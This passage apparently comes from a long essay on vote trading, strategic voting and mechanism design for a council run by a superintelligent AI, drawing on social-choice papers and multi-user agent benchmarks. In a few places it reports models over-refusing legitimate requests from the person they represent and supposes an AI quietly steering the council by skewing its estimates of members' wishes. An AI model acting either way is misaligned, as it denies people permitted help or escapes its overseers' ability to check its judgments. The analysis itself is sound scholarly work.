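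| Orders adopted | Ana | Ben | Chen | What a majority would rather have |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | Medicine and defence (Ana and Ben) |
| Medicine and defence | 2 | 2 | −6 | Medicine alone (Ana and Chen) |
| Medicine alone | 5 | −3 | −3 | None (Ben and Chen) |
| All three | −1 | −1 | −1 | None (everybody) |

The other four of the eight possible packages are the same as these with the names changed. Each order can only pass or fail, so the cycle appears only when members compare whole packages, not when they vote on a single order.

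### Why a profitable trade implies a cycle

The cycle does not depend on these particular numbers. Bernholz (1973) proved in *Logrolling, Arrow paradox and cyclical majorities* that if a majority can gain by trading votes on two yes-or-no questions, majority preferences among the packages must contain a cycle. Thomas Schwartz and several others independently reached much the same result at about that time, and R. E. Park had published a version in 1967 that attracted little notice.

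The simplest proof is in Miller's *Logrolling and The Arrow Paradox*, and it covers any number of questions. When members vote sincerely on each order separately, the result is the no-trade package, which in the example contains no orders. Every other package settles at least one order against the wishes of a majority, and that majority prefers the same package with only that decision reversed. Every package except the no-trade one therefore loses to some other. If a majority can also gain by trading, the no-trade package loses too, so every package can be beaten. Since the example has only eight packages, repeatedly moving from one package to another that beats it must eventually lead back to an earlier package, forming a cycle.

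The converse also holds. If every package loses to some other package, then some majority prefers another package to the no-trade one, and its members can get it by agreeing how to vote. If one package beats all the others, it must be the no-trade package, so trading can never lead a council to a Condorcet winner that separate votes would have missed.

The proof assumes an odd number of members, no indifference about any order, and simple majority voting. If each order needed all three votes, Ana and Ben could not trade votes in a way that harmed Chen. The proof also assumes that preferences are separable, so a member's view of one order does not depend on what happens to the others. Suppose a satellite and a launch site are each a waste of money alone but valuable together. If members vote on each as though the other will fail, both fail. An agreement to pass both would please everybody,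 and there would be no cycle.

The last condition is that a majority must gain. In a council of three, any two traders are a majority, but in a larger one they are not. Miller, in *Logrolling, Vote Trading, and the Paradox of Voting*, traces much of the confusion in the early literature to this difference. A council of five shows why it matters:

| Member | Medicine order | Defence order | Both |
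|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +5 | −3 | +2 |
| Ben | −3 | +5 | +2 |
| Chen | −3 | −3 | −6 |
| Dina | +1 | −3 | −2 |
| Emil | −3 | +1 | −2 |

Each order fails 3–2 on its own. If Ana and Ben trade votes, both pass 3–2, although three of the five members end up worse off. Passing nothing is the Condorcet winner, so the trade overturns a Condorcet winner even though there is no cycle. Dina and Emil can undo this with another trade, in which she drops her mild support for medicine and he drops his mild support for defence.

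### Whether trades make members better off

James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock made the best-known case for vote trading in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). An ordinary vote gives a member who barely cares the same weight as one who cares intensely, and trading lets strong preferences count for more. Their argument holds in the example if each project costs the other members 1 each instead of 3. Members voting on each project separately would still reject all three, although each would add 5 − 1 − 1 = 3 to the council's total. If they all agree to support every project, each member gains 3.

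The cost matters so much because the two traders ignore the third member's losses. Ana and Ben gain from their trade whenever a project costs each of the others less than 5, but the council gains only if that cost is below 2.5. Between those figures, the trade benefits the traders but harms the council. In a council of nine, five members can pass one another's projects. They gain if each project is worth more than four times as much to its sponsor as it costs each other member, but the council gains only if it is worth more than eight times that cost.

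Tullock also claimed that if logrolling is the norm, "the problem of the cyclical majority vanishes". Bernholz's result contradicts this, and cycles can occur even when trading does good. If each project costs each member 1, the package of all three projects gives everybody 3, but Ana and Ben can drop Chen's project and get 4 each. Chen can then lure Ana away as before.

Adding up gains and losses assumes that one member's 5 is comparable with another's. The paradox of vote trading, which William Riker and Steven Brams described in 1973, is a case against trading that does not need this assumption. *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?* (Casella and Macé, 2020) sets out their example, in which three members vote on six orders. Each order benefits two members, one by 3 and the other by 2, and costs the third 4. If nobody trades, all six pass and each member ends with a net gain of 2.

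Ben and Chen can improve on this. There is one order that Ben mildly supports and Chen hates, and another that Chen mildly supports and Ben hates. Each agrees to vote against the order he mildly supports, so both orders fail. The other two pairs then do the same with the remaining four orders:

| Trade | Ana | Ben | Chen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ben and Chen defeat two orders | −4 | 4 | 4 |
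| Ana and Ben defeat two more | −2 | 6 | −2 |
| Ana and Chen defeat the last two | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each trade benefits both traders, but all three members end up worse off than if nobody had traded. No pair can improve the outcome from there.

The three projects can lead to a similar loss if members deal in secret. Suppose each pair makes a bargain without knowing about the other two. Each bargain seems to be worth 2 to both parties, but together the bargains commit everybody to vote for everything, so all three projects pass and each member ends at −1. Riker and Brams's case is more troubling because their traders can see every earlier deal. In both cases, the three members could easily avoid the loss by negotiating together, since all of them would gain by cancelling their bargains.

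### When members cannot break a trade

A trade lasts only as long as members keep their promises, and early writers often left open whether they had to. Casella and Palfrey (2018), in a theoretical paper also called *Trading Votes for Votes*, treat votes as physical ballots, each marked with the name of a proposal. Members exchange ballots before the vote, so nobody can go back on a deal. Members are also short-sighted, accepting any trade that would benefit them if the vote were held immediately afterwards.

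Under these assumptions, there is always some sequence of trades that leads to a stable point, where no group of members can gain by trading further. If only pairs trade, and they exchange only the ballots needed to change a result, every sequence ends at such a point. In the proof, each member's score is calculated by multiplying the number of ballots she holds on each proposal by how much she cares about it, then adding up the results. Ana starts with one ballot on each project, so her score is 5 + 3 + 3 = 11. After she swaps her defence ballot for Ben's medicine ballot, it is 10 + 0 + 3 = 13. All but a limited number of trades raise both traders' scores, and scores have a ceiling, so trading must stop.

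Larger groups can trade in circles. In one of Casella and Palfrey's examples, four members of a committee of seven make a joint deal, and then two pairs trade back, which returns every ballot to its original owner. But if every profitable trade has some chance of happening next, the members will eventually reach a stable point.

In the three-project example, trading stops after the first deal. Ana now holds two medicine ballots, Ben holds two defence ballots, and each of them still has a space ballot. Chen would like to persuade Ana to drop defence, but Ana no longer has a defence ballot. A majority still prefers medicine alone, as Bernholz's theorem requires, but it no longer holds enough ballots to defeat defence. Ana and Ben end at 2 each and Chen at −6. If Chen had reached Ana first, Ben would have ended at −6.

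Casella and Palfrey prove that if groups of any size may trade, the stable result is always Pareto optimal, meaning that no other package would be better for some members and worse for none. This rules out Riker and Brams's paradox, but it is a weak guarantee, because the outcome 2, 2 and −6 is also Pareto optimal. Casella and Palfrey also show that trading is certain to reach a Condorcet winner, if one exists, only when there are three voters or two proposals. That is why Dina and Emil could undo Ana and Ben's deal, but might not have been able to if there had been a third order.

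One stable arrangement is always possible, in which a single member holds a majority of the votes on every proposal. Selling votes for money leads to it much more directly than swapping them. In *Competitive Equilibrium in Markets for Votes*, Casella, Llorente-Saguer and Palfrey (2012) found that in their model of a vote market, any trade ends with one person in control, and the members do worse on the whole than under a simple majority vote.

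### The laboratory study

Casella and Palfrey (2017) ran a vote-trading experiment with 85 university students, who were put into committees of five that voted on two or three proposals. Students could see how many points every member would earn from each result and who held which votes. A student could offer a vote on one proposal in exchange for a vote on another. If another member accepted, the student who made the offer could confirm or refuse the trade. Trading lasted two or three minutes, and each new trade added ten seconds. The computer then cast every vote for the side its holder preferred. Students took part in up to thirteen paid rounds and earned an average of $36.

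The student committees made an average of 2.25 trades per round with two proposals, and 3.0 and 2.5 in the two versions with three proposals. About a third of the accepted offers fell through because the student who made the offer refused to confirm it.

Trading usually stopped at or near a stable point, where no pair could gain by another trade. With two proposals, 76 per cent of rounds ended at a stable point, as did 64 per cent in each of the three-proposal versions. More than 80 per cent of rounds ended within one trade of stability. Simulated traders who swapped votes at random reached stability less often, even though random swaps often pile up votes on one side until no single trade can change anything.

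The students did not reach the final distribution of votes in the way the theory describes. Only 17 to 26 per cent of trades immediately benefited both traders, and more than 40 per cent changed nobody's earnings. Many students seem to have collected votes on the proposals they cared about as a precaution. They were also poor at foreseeing where the trading would lead. Fewer than 10 per cent of trades left both traders better off at the end of the round than just before the trade, and with three proposals, trades that ended in losses were more than twice as common. In the published version, Casella and Palfrey (2021) likewise report that stability predicts the final distribution of votes well, but that the theory's account of individual trades has less support.

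The experiment could not have shown a benefit from trading, because in all three versions the committee earned the most in total if nobody traded. In one of the three-proposal versions, the theory predicts that trading will replace the Condorcet winner with a result that cuts the committee's total from 153 points to 125. The students mostly avoided this loss. The no-trade result was the most common in every version, partly because many of their trades had no effect. In their review of the theory and experiments, Casella and Macé conclude that trading votes, whether for other votes or for money, is typically inefficient, and that vote budgets look more promising.

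### What a superintelligence would change

What follows is reasoning from these results.

An AI could find trades that no member would notice. By Riker and Brams's conditions, two members can trade when they are on opposite sides of two questions, each is winning one and losing the other, each cares more about the question they are losing, and each casts a deciding vote on the question they are winning. To check this, a member must know roughly how strongly every colleague feels about everything on the agenda. Twenty pending orders make more than a million possible packages, and some of the profitable trades will involve four or five members and a dozen orders. In the laboratory, the students often missed profitable trades even with only two or three proposals and everybody's preferences on the screen. A council with a superintelligence should expect far more successful trading, and fewer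 of the mistakes that left the students with the better result.

The same ability could do good if the AI advised all the members together and looked only for packages that leave nobody worse off. It would then suggest adopting all three projects when each costs the others 1, but would find no such package when each costs the others 3.

The larger change is in how trades are enforced. Trades in a parliament depend on promises. If Ana's order comes up first and Ben votes for it, she gains 3 by voting against his order afterwards. Ben can foresee this and may refuse to trade. Concern for her reputation can keep Ana honest, since she gains 3 once by breaking her promise and may lose 2 at every later meeting. But such trades are still fragile, and their fragility protects people in Chen's position.

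A faithful AI could remove this risk by carrying out conditional orders. The simplest would tell it to begin the medical project only if the council also adopts the military one, and to stop the medical project if the council cancels the military one. This makes betrayal harder but does not stop the cycle, because Ana and Chen can use their two votes to replace the arrangement with a new order for medicine alone. Ana and Ben would have a much stronger arrangement if each privately authorised the AI to cast their votes as they have agreed, and neither could withdraw the authority alone. They would then have exchanged ballots as Casella and Palfrey imagine, and Chen could no longer bid for Ana's vote.

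Binding trades would therefore stabilize the council but might make it worse. Whoever trades first gets a lasting advantage, so each member has a reason to hurry. An AI adviser could find and conclude a trade within seconds of seeing the agenda. Two members might also bind themselves to vote together on every future question. Chen would then lose the protection that shifting majorities give a minority, perhaps permanently.

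Members could also offer transfers instead of votes. *Unlocking Democratic Efficiency* (2023) studies promises of transfers that depend on a vote's outcome, and finds that nobody can overturn certain sets of promises once members reach them. Chen, who stands to lose 6, might promise Ana and Ben 2.5 each if neither of their projects passes. All three would be better off than after the trade, but Chen would be paying 5 to prevent projects that Ana and Ben could not have passed without each other. Members would soon learn to propose harmful orders in the hope of being paid to stop.

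### Remedies and their costs

**Secret ballots** make it hard to check whether a trading partner kept a promise, but they hide almost nothing in a council of three. If Ben's order fails, he knows that both other members voted against it, including Ana. Secret ballots work better in a council of fifteen, where eight members whose bargain fails can't be sure who defected, especially if the council announces only whether an order passed. The AI must not see the ballots, because a member could ask it how others voted or use it to prove their own vote. A council that votes in secret also loses the protection that published ballots offer against misreports.

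**One-subject orders** stop members from writing both halves of a trade into a single text. If one order covers medicine and defence, Ana and Ben can pass it in a single vote without having to trust each other, whereas separate votes require a promise. The rule doesn't prevent trades that rely only on promises, as Ana and Ben's did in the example. It also makes mutually beneficial packages harder to adopt, and somebody has to decide what counts as one subject. A reactor and its safety inspections clearly belong in the same order. A hospital probably needs its own, but its supporters may insist that it belongs with the reactor because it needs the power.

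**Voting on whole packages** lets members link projects openly instead of through private bargains. The members rank all eight packages. Majority preferences among the packages still form a cycle, so the result depends on the counting rule. A Borda count does well if ballots are sincere. If members who are indifferent between packages split the points equally, doing nothing wins when each project costs the others 3, with 12 points against 11 for each pair of projects. When the cost is 1, adopting all three wins, also with 12 points. But Ana can change the first result by falsely ranking the package of medicine and defence first and doing nothing last. That package then wins and she gets 2. The number of packages also doubles with every added order, so in practice somebody will have to choose a shortlist, which gives them power over the result.

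**Delay** gives members who lose from a trade time to break it up. Suppose an order takes effect only if the council confirms the same package at a second meeting, where members can propose changes. Chen can make Ana his offer between the meetings, and any replacement for the first package needs its own confirmation. Since every package can lose to another, the council may never confirm any of them. Confirming none is the best result when each project costs the others 3, but when the cost is 1, delay may prevent a package that would give everybody 3. Delay also works badly in emergencies, and it does not help against binding trades, because Chen cannot win over a member who is unable to change her vote. But some delay would be worth having if the AI could otherwise finish a project before the losers heard of the trade.

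**A refusal to enforce private bargains** would bring back the risk of broken promises. The AI would not cast votes under an agreement between members, hold anything as security for one, or make one member's order depend on how another votes. It would still accept conditions about the world, such as building the reactor only if the design passes inspection. The two kinds of condition can be hard to tell apart, since Ana could ask for a medical project that begins only if the army has a new radar system, which is Ben's project. Members who meet often can also hold one another to their promises without the AI, and they might use another AI system to enforce their deals. The refusal would also prevent good bargains along with bad ones.

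A version with smaller drawbacks would have the AI enforce a bargain only if every member has seen it and agreed to it. With a cost of 3, Chen would refuse Ana and Ben's trade. With a cost of 1, all three could agree to adopt every project, and the AI would hold Ana and Ben to the agreement when they were tempted to drop Chen's project. However, each member can hold out for a better share, and Chen might demand something extra before agreeing.

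The council would need both this rule and the one-subject rule. Without the one-subject rule, Ana and Ben could avoid the AI's refusal by putting both projects in one order. Neither rule blocks an order that benefits two members directly, such as one that removes Chen from the council and divides his share of the AI's time. Ana and Ben could pass that 2–1 without trading votes, so only a higher voting threshold would stop them.

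## Deciding whether the AI counts votes or judges what members want

Ana and Ben's vote trade works only if the AI counts votes as members cast them. Ana votes for the military project although she dislikes it, and Ben does the same for the medical project. An AI that acted on members' real wishes would count Ana against the military project and Ben against the medical project, so both would fail 2–1.

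A council therefore has to decide what its AI should do with a ballot. The AI can apply the order rule to the ballots as cast, as a clerk would. Or it can use the ballots, along with members' speeches, messages and past choices, to estimate what members want, and act on that estimate. In the earlier Borda count, Ben ranked medicine last to help defence. A clerk would announce that defence had won 7–6. An AI that estimated what members want might recognise that Ben really ranks medicine second, correct his ballot and start on medicine, which would then win 8–7.

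### The argument that a superintelligence would see through any misreport

A short blog post, Technically Exists' *Superintelligence voting*, makes the boldest case for having the AI judge what members want. Voters write whatever they like on their ballots, and a superintelligence uses these and everything else it knows to pick the best winner. The blogger argues that strategic voting would never help, because the superintelligence would easily work out voters' true preferences even if they tried to deceive it. The blogger also argues that no other method could be more accurate, because the superintelligence would notice and use that method. The blogger's one reservation is that trying this before people know how to build an AI that wants what they want would probably be disastrous.

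The argument about accuracy doesn't account for people voting according to what they expect the AI to do with their votes. In the earlier vote on data centres, Ben honestly reports 70 because he knows the council will take the median. If the AI only promised to use whatever method seemed best after reading the reports, it might take the average, and Ben would report 190 in case it did. To do as well as the median, the AI would have to commit to the median in advance, and it would then be counting votes.

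A stronger argument for having the AI judge what members want is that they would never gain by voting strategically. But if the AI relies on ballots, speeches and messages, members control all of its evidence, and Gibbard's theorem still applies. The theorem would not apply if the AI could infer members' wishes from something they cannot alter, such as their conduct before the council existed or perhaps their brain activity. Nobody knows whether a superintelligence could do this reliably.

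Members who expected the AI to ignore false ballots would change their conduct as well. Ben might spend months arguing against medicine in meetings and cut his own department's medical budget. He could also change what he wants. If he bought shares in a radar company, he really would prefer defence more strongly, and an AI that read his mind perfectly would still favour him for it.

Correcting ballots can also undo useful results. In the first example, Ben voted for space, his second choice, which moved the council from medicine to the Condorcet winner. An AI that restored his true first choice would move the council back to medicine. A member can also end a majority cycle by conceding, and an AI that restored everybody's true rankings would restore the cycle. Members sometimes vote against a personal wish because it seems fair or because a colleague asked, so a ballot can record a member's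 decision as well as give evidence of what the member wants.

### Knowing everyone's wishes does not settle how to weigh them

Suppose the AI knows exactly how much each member would benefit from each option:

| | Medicine | Defence | Space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Ben | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Chen | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Total | 14 | 11 | 12 |
| Lowest | 2 | 1 | 4 |

Medicine has the highest total. Defence beats both of the others 2–1. Space gives the worst-off member a better result than either alternative. The AI needs a rule to choose between these, and it can't get one from its knowledge of the members. It also has to put three people's feelings on one scale, which Arrow doubted anyone could do. If it judged that Ben and Chen feel everything twice as strongly as these numbers imply, the totals would become 18 for medicine, 21 for defence and 20 for space, and defence would win on that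 measure too.

The members could not check the AI's judgement of what they want. Anyone can recount three ballots, but Ana cannot verify the AI's estimate of how strongly Ben feels. An AI that slightly preferred one outcome could steer the council towards it by adjusting its estimates a little, just as it could by drafting the council's options.

Similar questions arise in the law on fiduciaries, people such as trustees and doctors who have a legal duty to act loyally for someone else. Benthall and Shekman (2023), in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, describe two legal models of loyalty. Fiduciaries follow the instructions of the people they serve under the obedience model, and use their own judgement on those people's behalf under the best-interests model. The second model suits people who cannot follow what a complex system is doing, as would probably be the case for a council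 with a superintelligence.

It also requires somebody to work out what people's interests are, and Benthall and Shekman list several obstacles. Many sets of wishes can explain the same behaviour, and when people act irrationally, their behaviour alone cannot reveal what they want. An AI has to fill these gaps with assumptions. It might have to decide, for example, whether Ana's late nights on a medical project mean that she values medicine or that she hates leaving work unfinished. Whoever trained the AI would have chosen many of these assumptions, perhaps without noticing, and would therefore have some power over every decision the council made.

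### Learning from what members do

Fickinger and colleagues named this problem the multi-principal assistance game. In an assistance game with one person, an AI tries to help that person without knowing their preferences at first, and learns them by watching. The person gains by teaching it accurately. In the multi-principal version, the AI serves several people, and each would like it to favor their own preferences. Fickinger and colleagues proposed that people first show their preferences through their own work.

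In their main model, each person demonstrates a task once. The AI estimates what each person values, then does whatever gives the highest total value across all of them. Because the demonstrations determine what the AI does, Gibbard's result on rules that use chance applies, and only the kinds of lottery described earlier would make misleading demonstrations pointless.

Fickinger and colleagues showed that useful misreports are easy to compute against one widely used family of learning methods, which match the AI's behaviour to the average of the demonstrations. Some researchers had hoped that computing them would at least be hard. Suppose Ana wants the AI to spend 50 per cent of its time on medicine, while Ben and Chen demonstrate 20 and 30. If she demonstrates 50, the average is 33, but demonstrating 3 × 50 − 20 − 30 = 100 brings it to 50. With many features she may not be able to hit her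 target exactly, but a computer can quickly find the demonstration that comes closest.

In the first version of their paper, Fickinger and colleagues tested this in a small simulated grid world. One simulated person did best by behaving naturally when the other person's tastes overlapped with theirs, and by misleading the AI when their tastes did not overlap. A member would therefore need to know something about the others before deciding to mislead the AI, but this is seldom hard to learn in a council.

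Fickinger and colleagues give the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and that learned from people's messages. Within a day, pranksters had taught it to make racist remarks. They knew they were training it and lost nothing by sending extreme messages. The researchers think this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where users would have had something to lose by sending such messages.

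Their proof that honesty can be a member's best choice relies on the same kind of loss. Suppose again that the AI learns from how members use their personal allotments of its time. Ana values medicine at 10, defence at 9 and space at 0, and her allotment matters to her *w* times as much as the shared work. To pretend that she prefers defence, she must use her allotment on defence, which loses her *w* × (10 − 9). She can gain at most 10 from the shared work, so if *w* is more than 10, she does best by being honest, whatever the others do and whatever rule the AI follows.

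In general, the weight must exceed the highest value anyone can place on a result, divided by the smallest gap between anyone's favourite and their next best option. The weight must therefore be much larger when someone has a close second choice. If Ana valued defence at 9.9, *w* would have to exceed 100. The argument also assumes that each member has only one favourite, because a member with two equal favourites loses nothing by choosing either. In the grid world, the strategic person became honest once the weight exceeded 100, and the total benefit rose significantly.

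Smaller weights still reduce misreporting. Fickinger and colleagues work this out for three people and three options, where the AI adopts the option that most people demonstrate and breaks ties at random. Ana can gain by misreporting only if Ben and Chen demonstrate different options and neither is her favourite. If she is honest, there is a three-way tie, which is worth a third to her on average because each person's values for the options add up to 1. If she demonstrates her second choice, it wins.

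If her own demonstration has no weight, she gains whenever her second choice is worth more than a third to her, which is true of one third of all possible sets of values. If the demonstration matters as much as the AI's response, the gain must also outweigh what she loses by not using her allotment on her favourite, which is true of only one ninth of the possible sets. For any weight *w* on the demonstration, the share is 1/(3 + 6*w*).

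### When nearly all the benefit comes from the AI

| Weight of members' own actions compared with the AI's response | Share of possible values open to manipulation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% |
| 0.01 | 32.7% |
| 0.1 | 27.8% |
| 1 | 11.1% |
| 10 | 1.6% |

If the superintelligence's shared work is worth a hundred times as much to Ana as anything she does herself, the protection almost disappears. Fickinger and colleagues note that the weight on people's own actions falls as the AI acts more often after learning from them. A household robot might act a few hundred times after one lesson, and a superintelligence millions of times.

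A council could look for conduct that harms a member in ways the AI cannot make up for. Ana might value her reputation or her friendships, for example, and publicly campaigning for something she didn't believe in could damage both. But some members care little about either, and they could mislead the AI most easily. Members' records from before they joined the council are harder to fake, because they had no reason to deceive the AI then. This advantage wouldn't last, since people who hoped to join later would know that the AI would read their records. Old records would also be little help on new questions, such as whether to build a successor.

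Even when members act honestly, their choices may reveal only their favourites. Suppose Ana values three plans at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and Ben values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle plan has the highest total value, 0.8, but neither would choose it. Fickinger and colleagues propose a method in which people choose repeatedly and benefit from each option only the first time they choose it, so they work down their lists of preferences. An option scores 1 each time someone picks it in the first round, 1/2 in the second, and so on. The AI may stop the process at a random point and draw an option with equal chances. Otherwise, it draws the final option with chances in proportion to the scores.

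The worst-case loss grows roughly with the square root of the number of options. In the example, though, the middle plan wins only about three times in ten, no better than choosing a plan at random.

### Detecting some lies but not others

A superintelligence might catch some lies without being able to read minds. *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design* (Green and Laffont, 1986) studies cases where the truth limits which lies a person can tell. One of its examples, which Strausz works through in *Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information* (2017), adapts easily to a council.

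Suppose each department reports whether its need for extra AI time is low, medium or high. Every department wants the time, and the council wants to give it to those with medium or high need. The AI would catch a department with low need that claimed high need, but not one that exaggerated by a single step. If the AI could not detect any exaggeration, every department would make whichever claim earned the time, and the council could not tell the departments apart.

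If the AI grants time to every department that reports medium or high need, those with low need claim medium need and get time too. If it grants time only for reports of high need, departments with medium need claim high need, but those with low need can exaggerate by only one level and don't qualify. The time then goes to the right departments, but only because some of them lied, and the AI is left with a false record of their needs.

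The revelation principle, which would let the council build such strategies into its rule, therefore fails here. Green and Laffont showed that it still holds if, whenever low need can pass for medium and medium can pass for high, low can also pass for high. A lie detector that catches big lies and misses small ones breaks this condition. Singh and Wittman (2001), in *Implementation with partial verification*, suggest that the condition may be too restrictive for many economic settings. *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (2021) proves that when the condition fails, finding the best rule is NP-hard even with only two possible outcomes. Roughly, this means that no known method stays practical as the number of possible reports grows.

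Strausz's remedy is to separate what people claim from the evidence they must show. A department with medium need says so, and the AI then asks for the evidence expected of a department with high need. The medium-need department can produce that evidence, but a department with low need cannot. The right departments get the time without anyone making a false claim.

Catching lies can also replace the payments that keep members honest under the rules described earlier, though *Partial Verification as a Substitute for Money* (2018) points out that how well this works depends on the kind of rule. In *Costly Verification in Collective Decisions*, Erlanson and Kleiner (2019) found the best way to choose between a new policy and the status quo when checking a claim has a cost. Members may cast a plain vote, which has a fixed weight, or claim a specific strength of feeling, which carries more weight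 minus the cost of checking it. The council checks a claim only if it changes the result, and if the member lied, the council does the opposite of what that member wanted.

Suppose Ana claims that a new order is worth 10 to her. The AI counts a plain vote as 4 and deducts 1 for checking a claim. Ben and Chen cast plain votes against the order, so it passes by 10 − 1 − 4 − 4 = 1. The order would have failed if Ana had cast a plain vote, so the AI checks her claim. If the order is worth only 5 to her, the AI finds this out and rejects the order, so she gains nothing by lying.

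The method shares a weakness with the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payment. If Ben and Chen each claim to oppose the order at 100, neither claim alone changes the result, so the AI checks neither. A council could fix this by having the AI check any group of claims that together change the result.

Erlanson and Kleiner had verifiable facts in mind, such as what a merger would save. A council could use their method for claims that a reactor is safe or that a department is short of capacity. How strongly members feel is much harder to verify, and an AI with the power to rule that members were lying about their own wishes could reverse the council's decisions.

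### Servant of the council and adviser to each member

The AI that carries out the council's orders may also advise the members one by one. If Ben asks how to vote in the Borda count, the best advice for him is to rank medicine last, at Ana and Chen's expense. If the AI judges wishes instead of counting votes, false ballots matter less, but anything Ben tells it in private becomes evidence. If he admits he could live with medicine, the AI may count that against defence, so members would soon stop confiding in it.

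Benthall and Shekman describe a duty of impartiality for trustees and company directors whose beneficiaries disagree. The duty requires them to balance beneficiaries' interests without self-interest or favouritism, but not to treat beneficiaries equally, and directors may change the weights they give different shareholders as circumstances change. This standard is too loose for a council whose members have equal votes.

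The AI could refuse all strategic advice, explaining how the Borda count works but not recommending a ballot. But Ben could get around this by asking who would win if he ranked medicine last and the others voted sincerely, which is just arithmetic. He could also ask a different AI, so the refusal would favour whichever member had the best alternative AI.

Today's models already find it hard to guard one person's interests without refusing too much. In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi (2026) tested 13 models that represented one person while talking to another, for example as a car seller's agent who must not reveal the lowest acceptable price. Nine models failed in at most about 20 per cent of cases. Three failed in more than half, mostly by refusing legitimate requests from the person they represented. Better instructions and further training reduced one kind of failure only by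 increasing the other. A council's AI would have a harder task because it would represent the people on both sides of the conversation.

Alternatively, the AI could give every member the best strategic advice. That is fairer, but in the Borda example it may lead both Ana and Chen to retaliate against Ben, which produces the tie between medicine and space. The AI could avoid this by advising only Ana to retaliate, but it would then be deciding the result.

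A third rule would require publishing all strategic questions and answers before the vote. Ana and Chen would see Ben's plan and could respond or confront him. Members would probably ask fewer questions, and each would want to ask last, when the others could no longer react. A deadline for questions, followed by simultaneous ballots, would reduce the advantage of asking last. Publication would also discourage members from asking for private help with honest doubts, such as whether they had understood a proposal.

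It is probably best for the AI to publish one analysis of each rule for all members and to keep what they tell it in private out of its advice and its count. The problem is smallest under a strategy-proof rule, where the best strategic advice to members is to report their preferences honestly.

### How today's models handle several people's instructions

In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built Muses-Bench, a set of tests of how language models serve several people at once, and ran 26 models on it. In the first test, users of different rank send the AI requests that may conflict. A chief executive might order a halt to the development of new models while an engineer asks the AI to continue. The AI must choose which requests to accept by following the higher-ranking user and the company's overall aim, then carry them out. In the second, it must protect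 confidential information, such as a salary database, while still helping authorised users. In the third, it schedules meetings for people with different calendars.

All scores run from 0 to 100. The selection score measures how well the model picks the requests to follow, with deductions for both wrong acceptances and wrong refusals. These are 12 of the 26 models:

| Model | Selecting requests | Carrying them out | Protecting secrets | Helping authorised users | Scheduling | Average |
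|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 | 90.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 | 87.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 | 85.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 | 83.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 87.1 | 86.6 | 94.9 | 78.2 | 67.1 | 82.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 75.6 | 92.2 | 97.6 | 74.8 | 73.1 | 82.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.9 | 79.9 | 77.3 | 97.5 | 62.5 | 82.6 |
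| Qwen3.5-397B | 69.5 | 85.7 | 97.0 | 72.8 | 68.4 | 78.7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 71.4 | 80.3 | 89.4 | 89.0 | 47.4 | 75.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 82.5 | 100.0 | 61.2 | 59.7 | 72.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.1 | 87.4 | 84.7 | 90.1 | 48.5 | 70.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.8 | 29.8 | 82.2 | 59.2 | 23.0 | 41.8 |

Nearly every model carried out requests less accurately when users were in conflict. Accuracy fell from 94.2 to 91.2 for GLM-5.3, from 94.2 to 86.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 92.4 to 82.0 for Qwen3.5-397B. Models also protected secrets less reliably as conversations went on, with Claude Sonnet 5's score falling from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. In the scheduling test, Yang and colleagues kept the calendars the same but had one organiser speak for all the participants, and four models' success rates rose by 15 to 32 points. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to come from keeping track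 of several independent people.

In one check, they gave the highest authority to the person with the most junior title, often an intern, and told the models that authority did not depend on titles. Three of the four models were almost unaffected, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell by 6.7 points. A council's AI might similarly give a president's wishes more weight than those of a junior member with an equal vote. If it did, members who found out would have a reason to imitate the way a president speaks.

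Muses-Bench tests whether models obey a stated hierarchy, and Yang and colleagues leave the weighing of conflicting preferences to future work. Even the scheduling test, which gives everyone equal weight, only requires the AI to find a time that suits all the required people, not to decide whose loss matters more. A high score would therefore be good evidence that a model could follow a council's adopted rule, but little evidence that it could judge fairly between Ana, Ben and Chen. The models tested are also far from superintelligent, and all the users were simulated.

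*Harness-MU* (Fan, Nie and Dai, 2026) uses an ordinary program outside the model to determine who may see what and whose instructions take precedence. On Muses-Bench, this prevented leaks in all the access-control attacks and raised accuracy in following instructions by up to 48.9 percentage points across four models. A council could likewise apply its order rule through an ordinary program that any member could inspect. The program would count the ballots and give the AI only the result.

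The AI's estimate of members' wishes could still be useful as a warning. If Ben's ballot contradicted everything he had said in meetings, the AI could ask him to confirm it before the count and then accept his answer. Benthall and Shekman give the example of an email provider that keeps deleted messages for a short time in case the user deleted them by accident. The AI could likewise delay an order that seemed to be a mistake, if the council had set a limit on the delay in advance.

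The AI would also have to judge what members want when an order is vague, since counting votes can't determine what "work on medicine" means. It could guess less by asking the whole council and recording the answer where every member can read it.

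## Measuring how exposed a given council is

Before the council adopts its rule, a designer can test it with the ordinary program that counts the ballots. The designer runs the program on every set of rankings the members might hold and checks whether any member would have done better with a different ballot. With three members and three options, there are 216 such sets, and each member has six possible ballots.

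### The enumeration test

1. Run the rule on all 216 profiles and store the winners in a table.
2. For each profile and each member, look up the winner under each of the member's five false reports. A false report only turns one profile into another, so the answer is already in the table. These are the 3,240 cases counted earlier.
3. Count a gain whenever the member's true ranking puts the new winner above the old one.
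4. For each gain, record whether a majority preferred the old winner, and whether the council could reverse the new order.

The table below gives the results for three rules. In the first, used in the earlier examples, each member names one option, and Ana's choice wins if all three differ. The second is a Borda count that breaks ties alphabetically (defence, medicine, space). The third adopts the Condorcet winner or, if there is none, leaves the AI on its current order, medicine.

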